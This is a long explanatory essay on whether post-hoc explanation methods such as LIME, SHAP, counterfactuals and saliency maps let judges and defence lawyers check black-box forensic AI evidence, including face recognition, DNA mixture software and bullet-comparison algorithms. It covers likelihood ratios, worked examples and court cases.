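# Whether post-hoc explanations let judges and defence counsel check black-box AI evidence in criminal cases

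## AI evidence in criminal cases and the people who must check it

Police forces, forensic laboratories and prosecutors use software to help work out who committed a crime. Some programs search a database for a face caught on camera. Others estimate whose DNA is in a stain, pick out the sound of a gunshot, or compare the scratches on two bullets. Their results can lead to an arrest, and some are presented to a jury. Lawyers usually discuss all of these programs as artificial intelligence (AI), using the term broadly to cover both statistical software and systems that learn from examples. According to the US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), some forensic practitioners would not count the DNA programs as AI.

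Often nobody in court can follow how an AI program got from the evidence to its result. One popular remedy is to have the program, or a second piece of software, produce an explanation after the result. Whether such an explanation lets a judge or defence lawyer check the evidence is an open and pressing question. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, found only limited data on how many agencies use AI, but enough documented use to suggest that adoption has outpaced any shared standards for evaluating and overseeing the tools.

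### What goes in and what comes out

A face recognition search starts with a probe photo, a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a surveillance camera. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, describe how a police officer picks the photo, sometimes edits it, picks a database to search, and gets back a list of possible matches to compare with the probe by eye. The software finds the face in the image, converts it into a set of numbers called a "faceprint", and searches the database for similar faceprints. Some of those numbers measure things a person could name, such as the distance between the eyes. Others come from neural networks, models that stack many layers of calculation, and Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, point out that nobody can easily describe the features these networks use.

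Facial recognition software gives each candidate a similarity score, and a high score means only that two images are alike by the software's measure. A larger database is more likely to include the right person, but the Department of Justice warns that a search of it is also more likely to return a stranger who both scores high and looks like the right person to the officer.

DNA mixture software, or probabilistic genotyping, deals with samples too messy for an analyst to read by hand: small or degraded traces, often from several people. The analyst enters the genetic profile from the crime scene and a comparison profile, typically the defendant's. The analyst also enters an estimate of how many people contributed to the mixture, and two competing hypotheses. One might be that the defendant and two unknown people left the DNA, the other that three unknown people did. Out comes a likelihood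 ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other:

LR = P(evidence | hypothesis 1) / P(evidence | hypothesis 2)

A ratio of 1,000 means that these DNA results would be a thousand times more probable if the defendant were a contributor than if he were not. The odds that he contributed also depend on the rest of the case, so reading the ratio as "the odds are a thousand to one that he contributed" is an easy and potentially serious mistake. If everything else put those odds at 1 to 10,000, the DNA result would raise them a thousandfold to 1 to 10, and he probably did not contribute. The ratio also depends on choices that people make before the software runs. The Department of Justice notes that programs can produce different results because they differ in their statistical methods, population data and assumptions.

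Gunshot detection is the simplest of the four to describe by its input and output. The system takes in sound, reports that a gun was fired, and estimates where. It can be wrong about whether there was a gunshot or about its location.

Bullet comparison measures how well the scratches on two bullets match. Usually, one bullet comes from the crime scene and the other from a test shot with the suspect's gun.

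### How the bullet-comparison algorithm works

Gunmakers cut spiral grooves into a barrel to make the bullet spin. Tiny flaws in the raised strips between the grooves (the lands) leave scratches, or striations, on the passing bullet. Firearms examiners assume that these striations are unique to the barrel. They compare two bullets under a microscope and choose one of three conclusions: identification (same gun), elimination (different guns) or inconclusive. *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments* explains that the method most American examiners follow doesn't set how many matching marks an identification requires. In Physics Today's *Firearms forensics is becoming more quantitative* (2024), the statistician Alicia Carriquiry says that two examiners can disagree about the same pair of bullets, and that one examiner can change his mind six months later.

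Carriquiry helped build the best-known attempt at a more objective method. *Automatic Matching of Bullet Land Impressions* (Hare, Hofmann and Carriquiry, 2016) describes a procedure that works roughly as follows.

1. An analyst scans the bullet with a microscope that records height, which gives a 3D map of the strip of surface that each land has scratched. Strips with too much damage drop out.
2. The program takes a slice across the map. It starts near the base of the bullet and moves up until two slices 25 micrometres apart have a correlation of at least 0.95, a sign that the surface there is sound.
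3. It trims off the raised edges where the strip meets the grooves, fits a smooth curve to the rest, and subtracts that curve to remove the roundness of the bullet. What remains is a jagged profile of peaks and valleys about two millimetres long, which Hare and colleagues call the signature.
4. To compare two signatures, the program slides one along the other until they agree best. The measure is their correlation: the covariance of the two lines divided by the square root of the product of their variances. It is 1 when the lines rise and fall in perfect step and near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other.
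5. From the aligned pair it computes a handful of features. Among them are the correlation itself, the number of peaks and valleys that match, the number that do not, the longest unbroken run of matches, and the average gap in height between the lines.
6. A random forest turns the features into a match score from 0 to 1. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the correlation exceeds some value, that ends in "match" or "non-match". A random forest grows many trees, each from a different random part of the data, and pools their answers. This one has 300.

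The random forest combines several features because no single one is good enough to tell whether two lands came from the same barrel. In Hare and colleagues' data, one pair of lands from different barrels had twelve matching marks in a row, which looks like strong evidence of a match unless one also compares the rest of the two signatures.

A bullet from a six-land barrel has six strips, so comparing two bullets gives a grid of 36 scores. If both came from the same gun, six of the 36 should be high, and they should fall along a diagonal because the lands keep their order around the barrel. The average of those six is the overall score for the two bullets. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) uses mock testimony with scores of this kind, pairing 0.989 with an identification, 0.034 with an elimination and 0.34 with an inconclusive result.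 The random forest that produces the scores does not set the cut-offs between these conclusions. Hare and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a match in their own tests, but said this cut-off would probably be inappropriate in a real case, given the standard of reasonable doubt. The score is also not a likelihood ratio, and converting it into one requires a large reference collection of bullets from known guns, which the FBI and two partner institutes were still building when Physics Today reported on the project.

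The forest got all 10,384 land-to-land comparisons right, including 172 true matches, but it had been trained on those same comparisons. On the data held back from each tree, it called about one non-match in 10,000 a match and missed 22.67% of the true matches, or about 39 of the 172. It should do much better on whole bullets, since each one offers six chances to find a match. These results are based on 35 bullets from ten pistol barrels, a test that Hare and colleagues call unrealistic. Rogers and Vanderplas report that Vanderplas and other researchers validated the algorithm in 2020 on kinds of gun outside its training data.

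The algorithm is better known in research than in court. In 2024 forensic laboratories were only starting to test it, and the Department of Justice listed AI analysis of bullet marks among possible future uses. It is still a good worked example because its developers have published every step, which the makers of tools already used in casework often refuse to do.

### Leads and trial evidence

Police can use an AI result as an investigative lead, which tells them where to look next, without ever showing it to a jury. Trial evidence goes before the fact-finder, the jury or judge who decides the facts. DNA mixture results often serve as trial evidence, while police mostly use face recognition for leads.

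In *People v. Reyes*, a 2020 New York case that Garrett and Rudin discuss, police used face recognition as an investigative lead. A security camera had filmed someone stealing packages from a mailroom. The police ran a face search, which returned a single possible match, a mug shot. A detective compared the mug shot with the video and decided that it showed the thief. The prosecution did not offer the search as evidence. The judge classed face recognition with techniques that may help police find or rule out suspects but whose results are not admissible at trial.

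A face match used only as an investigative lead can still affect the trial. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court considered a witness's identification of the defendant from a set of photographs. If police built the set around a mistaken face match, the real culprit is not in it, so anyone the witness picks will be the wrong person. The jury then hears a confident eyewitness without learning about the software. The court ordered the prosecution to tell the defence which program the police had used, how it worked and which database they had searched. This seems right, because a wrong lead can do as much harm as a wrong exhibit and is harder to spot.

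### Judge, defence counsel and fact-finder

Before trial, the judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for the jury to hear. She also rules on disclosure (discovery in the United States), which is the prosecution's duty to hand over material to the defence.

Defence counsel has to work out what material to ask for, obtain it, read it for weak points, and explain those to the judge or jury in words they can use. Few lawyers can do this alone. Jin and Salehi interviewed 17 people in American public defence, the service for defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, and found that they relied heavily on expert witnesses and on the few colleagues who know the software. The experts told them which documents to request and where an output might be flawed.

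The fact-finder, who usually has no technical training, decides how much weight to give the evidence and sees only what the judge admits and the lawyers choose to present. If the defence misses an error, the jury has little chance of finding it.

### Two kinds of black box

Garrett and Rudin distinguish two reasons people call a model a black box. It may be too complex for anyone to follow, or somebody may be keeping it secret. A tool can have both problems.

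The bullet algorithm is complex but not secret, since anyone can download the code and plot the signatures. However, *Using LIME to Interpret a Random Forest Model*, an analysis of the same bullet data, describes random forests as accurate but difficult to interpret, and nobody can find the reason for a score by tracing it through 300 trees. Other tools use a simple formula that a company refuses to publish. Makers of DNA mixture software have claimed trade secrecy over programs that would be hard to follow even if they were public.

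A judge can remedy secrecy by ordering disclosure of the code, but this does not make the system any less complex. There are two main proposals for dealing with complexity.

One option is to use an interpretable model (also called a white-box or glass-box model), which is simple enough that a person can follow its actual calculation. Garrett and Rudin give an example from a neighbouring field, predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. Their example model predicts a new arrest if the person has more than three prior crimes, is a man of 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior crimes, and otherwise predicts none. A defendant can check each fact against his own record and see at once whether a mistake changed the prediction. How far models this simple can replace complex ones is disputed.

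The other proposal keeps the complex model and adds a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method or the model itself produces afterwards. For a bullet score, the explanation might state that the high correlation counted most towards the match. That statement may be accurate, but it can also contain errors of its own, and the calculation that produced the score remains as hard to follow as before.

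### When oversight is meaningful

A workable test of whether oversight exists in practice is whether people can learn that AI was used, understand the result, detect an error, and act on it. All four are necessary, but one person need not do them all.

Judges and defence counsel must know that AI was used before they can check it, and *Arteaga* shows why they must be told whether or not the result appears at trial. Warren and colleagues recommend that courts state in their findings when AI has informed a decision, and that defence counsel get full access to the tools and the reasoning.

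Understanding an output means knowing what it represents. A juror who reads a likelihood ratio of 1,000 as the odds of guilt has misunderstood it, as has a lawyer who reads a match score of 0.34 as a 34% chance that the gun fired the bullet.

Detecting an error takes more, as a case from bullet research shows. Rethwisch and Hofmann (2025), in *Interactive Visualization Framework for Forensic Bullet Comparisons*, examined scans of 40 bullets from each of 13 barrels. They used a display that let them click from a bullet's score down to the individual lands, signatures and scans. Six bullets labelled as coming from barrel D matched one another well but matched the other barrel D bullets badly. To check whether someone had scanned the grooves by mistake, they scanned some grooves, and the scores got worse. Fresh scans of the lands, however, matched barrel D well. They then compared one of the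 odd scans with bullets from the 12 other barrels and found that it matched barrel C, so someone had mislabelled the scans.

The algorithm had worked properly throughout. Its low scores were correct for the scans it had received, and a perfectly accurate explanation of any one score would have pointed to scratches that really did not match. The mistake came to light because there were other bullets to compare, the scans were available, and the bullets could be scanned again.

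For a court to act on an error, a lawyer must have time to object and a judge must be willing to hear the objection. Many public defenders have little time. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost three quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 150 felonies or 400 lesser charges per lawyer each year. In New Orleans, until shortly before 2019, some defenders had about seven minutes for each client.

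## Working out what the court needs to know about an AI result

A post-hoc explanation tries to describe how the software reached its result, but most of what a court has to decide about AI evidence depends on other facts. A lawyer with seven minutes for a client has to know to ask for those facts, and she may never do so if she settles for the explanation.

### Reasons for an output and reasons to believe it

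Suppose someone asks why a program matched two faces. One answer is that similar eye spacing and a similar jaw raised the score, which describes the calculation. Another is that in tests on thousands of pairs of photographs like these, pairs that scored this high nearly always showed the same person, which gives grounds for accepting the match. The first answer could be true even if the program is usually wrong.

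People often expect a description of how an AI system reached its result to also show whether the result is justified. Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on AI explanations treats them as a way to assess whether an automated decision is justified. Philosophers who study reasons distinguish a motivating reason, on which somebody acted, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of an act or a belief. How these categories apply to software is unsettled, and *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) leaves the question to further work.

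*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) compares two accounts of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output. The first requires that she be able to trace how the algorithm reached it. The second, which Durán defends under the name computational reliabilism, requires only that the algorithm be reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the calculation: test results, the science behind the method, and the care with which people built and maintained the algorithm.

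*From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024) uses as its test case a 2016 study by the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang. They trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and it was right about 90% of the time. Durán and colleagues point out that the network's outputs could be explained without much difficulty, for example by highlighting the eye spacing or the curve of the nose, but nobody should believe that a man is a criminal on that basis. The 90% accuracy is not enough either, because police supplied the photographs of criminals and the rest came from the web, so the network may have learned to tell the two sources apart. There is also no sound theory of how a face would reveal criminality, whereas everybody knows that faces help to identify people.

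Durán and colleagues, some of whom work at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, expect judges and juries to rely mostly on signs they can check, such as peer review, published standards and the expert's certification. That is convenient for a forensic laboratory, and a defence lawyer could fairly reply that certified experts make mistakes too. Still, these signs give the court some evidence of whether the result is true, even if some of them are weak, whereas a list of facial features mostly does not.

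Lawyers have their own reason to want an account of the calculation, because courts state reasons for their decisions and an appeal court reads those reasons to see whether the decision stands. *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary* (Porębski, 2024) argues from this tradition that tools which help judges decide criminal cases should use only interpretable models, because an approximate explanation leaves doubts that the law must resolve in the defendant's favour. This is a good argument about software that helps to write the judgment, but it applies less well to evidence, because a face match can be wrong even when the features behind it sound sensible.

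### Five questions for the fact-finder

A fact-finder who hears AI evidence needs answers to at least these questions:

1. Does the method work?
2. How often does it err in conditions like these?
3. Did people apply it properly in this case?
4. How much does the result add to the other evidence?
5. What else could account for it?

Writers disagree about whether the fact-finder must also understand the method. Swofford and Champod (2022), in *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, interviewed lawyers, judges, laboratory managers and scholars, and concluded that lay fact-finders need algorithms they can understand. Morrison, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *The opacity myth*, argued that the fact-finder instead needs to know whether anyone has tested the system under conditions close enough to those of the case, and whether it did well enough. Morrison and colleagues build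 forensic systems, so they have an interest in this answer. It seems right but incomplete, because it leaves out the last three questions on the list.

Post-hoc explanations come in several forms. A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. A saliency map is an overlay that marks the areas of an image that most affected the output. This section generously assumes that all of them are faithful, meaning that they describe what the model did without error.

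No post-hoc explanation can establish that a method works. An explanation comes from the model and its input, but whether a face match is right depends on who was standing in front of the camera. To find out how often the software is right, somebody has to run it on many cases with known answers and count the mistakes. A feature attribution might show that eye spacing contributed most to a match, but not how often two different people have such similar eye spacing.

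Error rates in conditions like those of the case are out of reach for the same reason. Durán and colleagues describe how an expert can work out what a face-comparison score is worth. She collects pairs of photographs with the same lighting, pose and resolution as the ones in the case, some showing the same person and some showing different people, and runs the software on all of them. The weight of a score s is then a likelihood ratio:

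LR(s) = how common s is among same-person pairs / how common s is among different-person pairs

In an invented example, a score of 80 from two sharp photographs might be 1,000 times as common among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs. If one image were a dim frame from a security camera, the same score might be only 20 times as common. The same features could have produced the score in both cases, and the explanation could be identical, but the second match would be 50 times weaker as evidence. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024) makes the related point that a fact-finder who wants to weigh an expert's opinion logically, rather than defer to it, needs the test data, whether the expert gives a flat conclusion or a likelihood ratio.

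A counterfactual explanation can help a little. If it shows that a slightly darker picture would not have matched, the defence knows that the result is fragile and has grounds to ask for tests on dark pictures. The tests are still needed because the explanation doesn't provide an error rate.

Explanations are more useful for checking whether people applied the tool properly. If an officer had retouched the eyes in the probe photo and a saliency map highlighted them, defence counsel could use the map to cross-examine him. With DNA software, a counterfactual explanation might show that the likelihood ratio falls sharply if the analyst assumes four contributors instead of three. Counsel would then know which assumption to challenge, but would need the laboratory's data to argue that it was wrong.

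Other mistakes, such as the mislabelled bullet scans, do not show up in the calculation. Durán and colleagues give another example, in which an expert compares two women's voices but does not restrict her comparison data to recordings of women. The similarity score could be sound and the likelihood ratio still wrong, because the fault lies in the recordings she used to interpret the score.

### An invented face search

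How much an AI result adds to the other evidence can be calculated, and a made-up case shows how little an explanation contributes to that calculation. Police compare a picture of a robber with a database of 1,000,000 people. The software has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, meaning it wrongly declares a match in one of every 100,000 comparisons between different people.

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

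So about 10 innocent people match. If the robber is in the database and the software matches him too, there are about 11 candidates, and each has about 1 chance in 11 of being the robber before anyone considers other evidence. The likelihood ratio gives the same result. Each person in the database started with odds of about 1 to 1,000,000, and a match multiplies those odds by 100,000, which gives 1 to 10, or 1 chance in 11. If there were only an even chance that the robber was in the database, the figure would fall to about 1 in 21.

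Suppose the defence lawyer has a perfectly faithful saliency map for her client, marking the eyes, the bridge of the nose and the jaw. The map looks sensible, but the maps for all 11 candidates could look just as sensible, even though ten of them are innocent, because the software picked every candidate for his resemblance to the robber.

If the police searched 10,000,000 people instead, about 100 innocent people would match, and the client's chance of being the robber would drop from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 101. His saliency map would stay the same, because it depends on the model and the two photographs, not on the number of people in the database.

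Other evidence can make up the difference. Suppose the client's phone was at the scene, and that this would be true of the robber but of only 1 in 1,000 innocent people. The odds that the client is the robber would rise from 1:10 to 100:1. An eyewitness who picked out his photograph would add much less, since all 11 candidates look like the robber. A saliency map adds nothing, because the odds already include the resemblance it describes.

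English courts have dealt with the same arithmetic in DNA cases. In *R v Adams*, a 1996 appeal by a man accused of rape, DNA was the only evidence against him. According to the Open University, the Court of Appeal said the judge should have asked the jury to suppose a match probability of 1 in 20 million and then translated it into a number of people in Britain. In a population of around 60 million, about three people would match. LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, from a London association of criminal solicitors, describes another case, in which a DNA expert testified that semen had come from the defendant, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. She could properly say how common a matching profile was, but weighing the match against the rest of the evidence was the jury's job.

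Some of the other possible reasons for a result lie outside the software. A candidate may be the robber's brother. A man's DNA may be in a stain because he visited the house the week before, in which case the software is right and he is still innocent. A counterfactual explanation considers only changes to the software's input, so it can show how different the DNA profile would have to be to lose the match, but not how the DNA got there.

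### NIST's four principles

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US government's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a good explanation from a correct answer. It proposes four principles for systems that need to be explainable, and accepts that some systems do not. The "explanation" principle requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, whether or not they are any good. The "meaningful" principle requires that the intended audience can understand them. "Explanation accuracy" requires them to reflect correctly how the system reached its output, which is close to what other researchers call faithfulness. Under "knowledge limits", a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough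 in its output.

Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the answer is right. A face-matching system could therefore give clear, faithful explanations and still match the wrong person. Their principle about knowledge limits comes closer to what a fact-finder needs. In their example, a program that classifies birds should report when a photograph is too blurred to identify the species. A face-matching program that rejected unusable security footage would protect defendants better than one that accepted it and explained the match. Someone would still have to test whether the program rejected the right images, and in 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of little work on such testing.

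They also apply the same principles to people, who do badly. In studies, people are inaccurate about which facial features they use to recognise someone. A human examiner who says the ears and hairline persuaded her may be sincere but wrong, so her explanation is no substitute for testing her either.

### When an explanation exposes a bad reason

A standard example, which Durán and colleagues themselves retell, is a good reply to much of this. A model seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. A saliency map that highlighted the background would expose the problem at once, and nobody who saw it would trust the model to classify a husky photographed in snow. Here the reason for an output clearly bears on whether to believe it.

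Testing might not have caught the mistake, because the model would score very well if the wolves in the test pictures also stood in snow. The same could be true of the criminal faces. A map that highlighted the lighting or the expressions might have led someone to ask where the photographs came from. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of post-hoc explanations could make a similar argument.

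However, a map that highlights the snow is strong evidence against a result, while one that highlights the animal is only weak evidence for it, since a model can focus on the right part of a picture and still get the answer wrong, as it did with ten of the 11 faces. Recognising that snow is irrelevant also takes outside knowledge. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, warn that people usually rely on intuition to judge a model from a description of it, although machine learning is often valuable because it finds patterns that defy intuition. If a face matcher relied heavily on the left ear, few jurors could tell whether that was a flaw or a useful discovery. To find out, someone would have to cover the ears and run the test again.

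Defence rights give another reason to demand explanations. Marcia, in *Taking Defence Rights Seriously*, argues that a defendant's rights to information and to prepare a defence are not effective when he cannot understand the evidence. But Marcia uses "explainability" broadly, to include performance figures and information about training as well as explanations of single results. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and treats explainability as a condition of admitting AI evidence, arguing that a court cannot assess reliability unless someone can explain how the system reached its conclusion and how certain that conclusion is. If "explanation" includes error rates, Morrison and colleagues are asking for much the same thing. The danger is that a court orders an explanation in this broad sense and the prosecution provides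 only a saliency map.

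## How the main explanation methods work

An expert who has to explain a finished AI result can choose from five main methods. LIME and SHAP are feature attributions, and the others are counterfactual explanations, saliency maps and reasons written by a language model. Each explains one output at a time because, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) note in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, there is no general way to summarise everything a black-box model does. Each method requires some access to the model and leaves the expert with choices that can change the explanation, so defence counsel who receives one should ask what those choices were.

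### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply for cases that closely resemble the one in question. In the same way, a small enough piece of a curve is nearly straight. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method. *An Application of LIME to a Random Forest* (Goode, 2019) applied it to the bullet-comparison algorithm of Hare and colleagues, roughly as follows.

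1. Start with one comparison between two lands, which the algorithm describes with nine features.
2. Make up 5,000 other comparisons by drawing new values for the nine features, based on how those values are spread in the training data.
3. Run the random forest on all 5,000 and record its scores.
4. Give each made-up comparison a weight according to how closely it resembles the real one.
5. Pick the few features that best predict the forest's scores. Goode used three.
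6. Fit a linear regression, which adds up the chosen features after multiplying each by a number. Those numbers are the explanation.

The fitted model g is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is a made-up case, f(z) is the black-box model's score for it, g(z) is the simple model's score, and w(z) is the weight. In Ribeiro and colleagues' version, the weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real case and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as D grows. The expert has to choose σ, the distance measure, the number of features and the method for making up cases. Goode points out in *Visual Diagnostics for a Model Explainer* (2019) that the software supplies default settings but no advice on adjusting them.

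With the default settings, one of Goode's explanations went badly wrong. The two lands did not match, and the forest correctly gave them a score of 0. LIME's simple model started from 0.700 and added the contributions of its three features:

0.700 − 0.044 + 0.039 − 0.034 = 0.661

The model meant to imitate the forest near this case gave the case a score of 0.661. It accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the forest's scores on the made-up comparisons. Two of its three features were measures of correlation that both had the value 0.27 for this pair, yet one counted towards a match and the other against. An expert who reported only the three features would have been describing a model that did not behave like the forest.

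Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no simple model that fits if the black-box model is complicated even for inputs similar to the case. They suggest estimating how well the simple model fits and presenting the result with the explanation. Defence counsel should ask for that estimate.

LIME can be very useful when the simple model fits. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a model sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, and got 94% right on held-back data. LIME showed that in one case the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. As with the model that detected snow instead of wolves, the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

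For photographs, LIME divides the image into patches, greys out different combinations of them and records how the output changes. It cannot explain an output that depends on a property of the whole image, such as its tint. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". LIME would have the same difficulty with a face matcher that reacted to the overall lighting.

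To use LIME, an expert doesn't need to know how the model works inside, but must be able to run it thousands of times on invented inputs. A defence expert who has only the laboratory's printed report therefore can't use it. Computing time is a small obstacle. Ribeiro and colleagues explained an output of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop, and one from a large image network in about ten minutes.

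An expert with a good LIME explanation could properly testify that, for comparisons close to this one, a simplified imitation of the software depends most on the correlation. She should also say how closely the imitation's outputs match the software's.

### SHAP

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides the credit for a model's score among the features that jointly produced it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among cooperating players.

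Suppose a bullet-comparison program uses only two features. Feature A is the correlation between the two signatures, and feature B is the number of matching peaks. The program gives a pair of lands a match score of 0.90. To share out the credit, the expert needs to know what the score would be if the program knew only some of the features:

| Features known | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.40 |
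| B only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the expert fills in values from reference data, a set of other comparisons. To get the score for "A only", she keeps the real value of A, tries many values of B from the reference data, and averages the resulting scores. The score of 0.10 with neither feature known is the average score across the reference data.

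The credit for a feature depends on when it arrives. Feature A raises the score by 0.30 if it comes first, but by 0.60 if B is already known. SHAP works out the contributions for every possible order and takes the average:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| B, then A | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

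The two credits sum to 0.80, equal to the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. An expert could tell a jury, "The average comparison in our reference data scores 0.10, and this pair scored 0.90. Of that 0.80 difference, the method credits 0.45 to the high correlation and 0.35 to the number of matching peaks."

Like any explanation of a single result, these credits do not show that the match is correct or how often scores of 0.90 are wrong. They also do not show that A caused anything outside the program, because the correlation raised the program's score whether or not one barrel scratched both bullets.

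In Rogers and Vanderplas's mock testimony, the expert concludes from a high score that the bullets "were most likely fired from the same barrel". A SHAP explanation does not support that inference.

The table gives a score of 0.30 without A, but a juror who hears that A's credit is 0.45 could also assume that removing A would lower the score by only 0.45, to 0.45. A adds 0.30 alone and B adds 0.20 alone, but together they add 0.80. SHAP divides the extra 0.30 equally between them. That is a reasonable convention, but the jury won't know about it if the expert quotes only the final credits.

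With more features, the general formula is:

credit for i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that does not include i, and |S| is the size of S. The sum runs over every such set. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the last is the rise in the score when i joins them. The nine features of the real bullet algorithm have 362,880 possible orders but only 512 combinations, so a computer can work through every combination. For models with many more features, the software has to estimate the credits from a sample.

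Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive method of assigning credit that has three properties. The credits must sum to the difference between the actual score and the starting score. A missing feature must get no credit. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's credit must not fall. The proof establishes how to divide the credit once somebody has filled in a table like the one above, but not how to fill it in.

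Features often rise and fall together. For example, signatures with a high correlation usually have many matching peaks. When the expert keeps the real correlation but borrows the number of peaks from other comparisons, she may be giving the model combinations that no real bullets would produce. Lundberg and Lee describe feature independence as an optional assumption that simplifies the computation, but it is a poor assumption for bullets. Using a different set of reference comparisons would also change the starting score and possibly the credits. LIME might rank the features differently even with the same table of inputs and outputs.

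The general version of SHAP needs reference data and the ability to run the model many times. A faster version for decision trees, TreeSHAP, works from the trees themselves, so it needs the model file.

Several forensic research projects from 2026 use SHAP, mainly to investigate computer crime. *EGAMA-RC* (2026) describes a system that searches a computer's memory for malicious software. The system uses TreeSHAP where the model supports it and LIME for some of the explanations shown to analysts. It groups the credits into categories, such as evidence that one program injected code into another. Its developers check whether the same features still rank highest when the input changes slightly, and they do not treat either method as proof of cause.

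*Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that SHAP suits forensic reports because the same input gives the same explanation. The explanation is the same only if the reference data and any random sampling also stay the same. The paper acknowledges that very little research covers SHAP's use in working forensic laboratories.

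*Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* goes furthest, attaching SHAP values to every prediction and presenting them as meeting a legal requirement of explainability. But no legal practitioner had evaluated the system, and it had not been tested in court proceedings. The work so far shows that a developer can supply SHAP values with every result, but not that a court should rely on them.

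### Counterfactual explanations

A bank could tell a customer that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and that it would have agreed if she had earned £45,000. This is an example from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who proposed such statements as a way to explain automated decisions without describing the model's internal logic. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, give the usual mathematical form:

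x* = argmin d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the actual input, f is the model, and y′ is the different output of interest. Many inputs x′ might produce y′. The formula selects the x′ at the smallest distance d from x, and the explanation is the difference between x and that x′.

For a simple tool, a computer can find the answer by trying everything. Yacoby and colleagues worked with a risk assessment that American judges use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It has only nine inputs, so they ran through all the combinations and kept those that differed from the real defendant in one respect and led to a different recommendation. (The eight judges who saw these explanations ignored them.)

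A neural network usually has too many possible inputs for this. Wachter and colleagues instead start from random values and adjust them step by step to minimise:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises missing the target output, and the second penalises moving away from the real input. Raising λ gives the target more weight, until the search finds an input whose output is close enough to it. The search normally uses the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Whoever calculates the explanation needs a good deal of access to the model, even though the person who receives it needs none.

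The expert's most important choice is how to measure distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their entrance exam score. One student had a GPA of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, and the network predicted that he would do slightly better than average. They then calculated what would have made the prediction exactly average:

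| How the distance treats the features | GPA | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Squares the raw differences | 1.5 | 38.4 |
| Adjusts for how much each feature usually varies | 3.1 | 34.0 |

The two distance measures give very different explanations of the same network's prediction for the same student. Under the first, he would have needed to halve his GPA, and under the second, to lose five points on the exam. The first measure tends to change the GPA because GPAs cover a much smaller range than exam scores. For another student, it produced an impossible GPA of −1.6. An expert who presents only one counterfactual should have to say how she measured distance and whether other measures gave a different answer.

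The same experiment shows how counterfactuals can help a defendant. For the Black students, the counterfactuals changed their race to white as well as their exam scores, which showed that the network's output depended on race. But race may still have affected the output even if a counterfactual does not change it, because each counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which the output depends.

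Wachter and colleagues also recommend using counterfactuals to check the data. If a small change to one entry would reverse the result, somebody should check that entry. This works well for something an analyst typed in, such as the number of contributors to a DNA mixture. It works less well for bullet features, because the correlation and the number of matching peaks come from the same scans, and a mistake in a scan would probably affect both.

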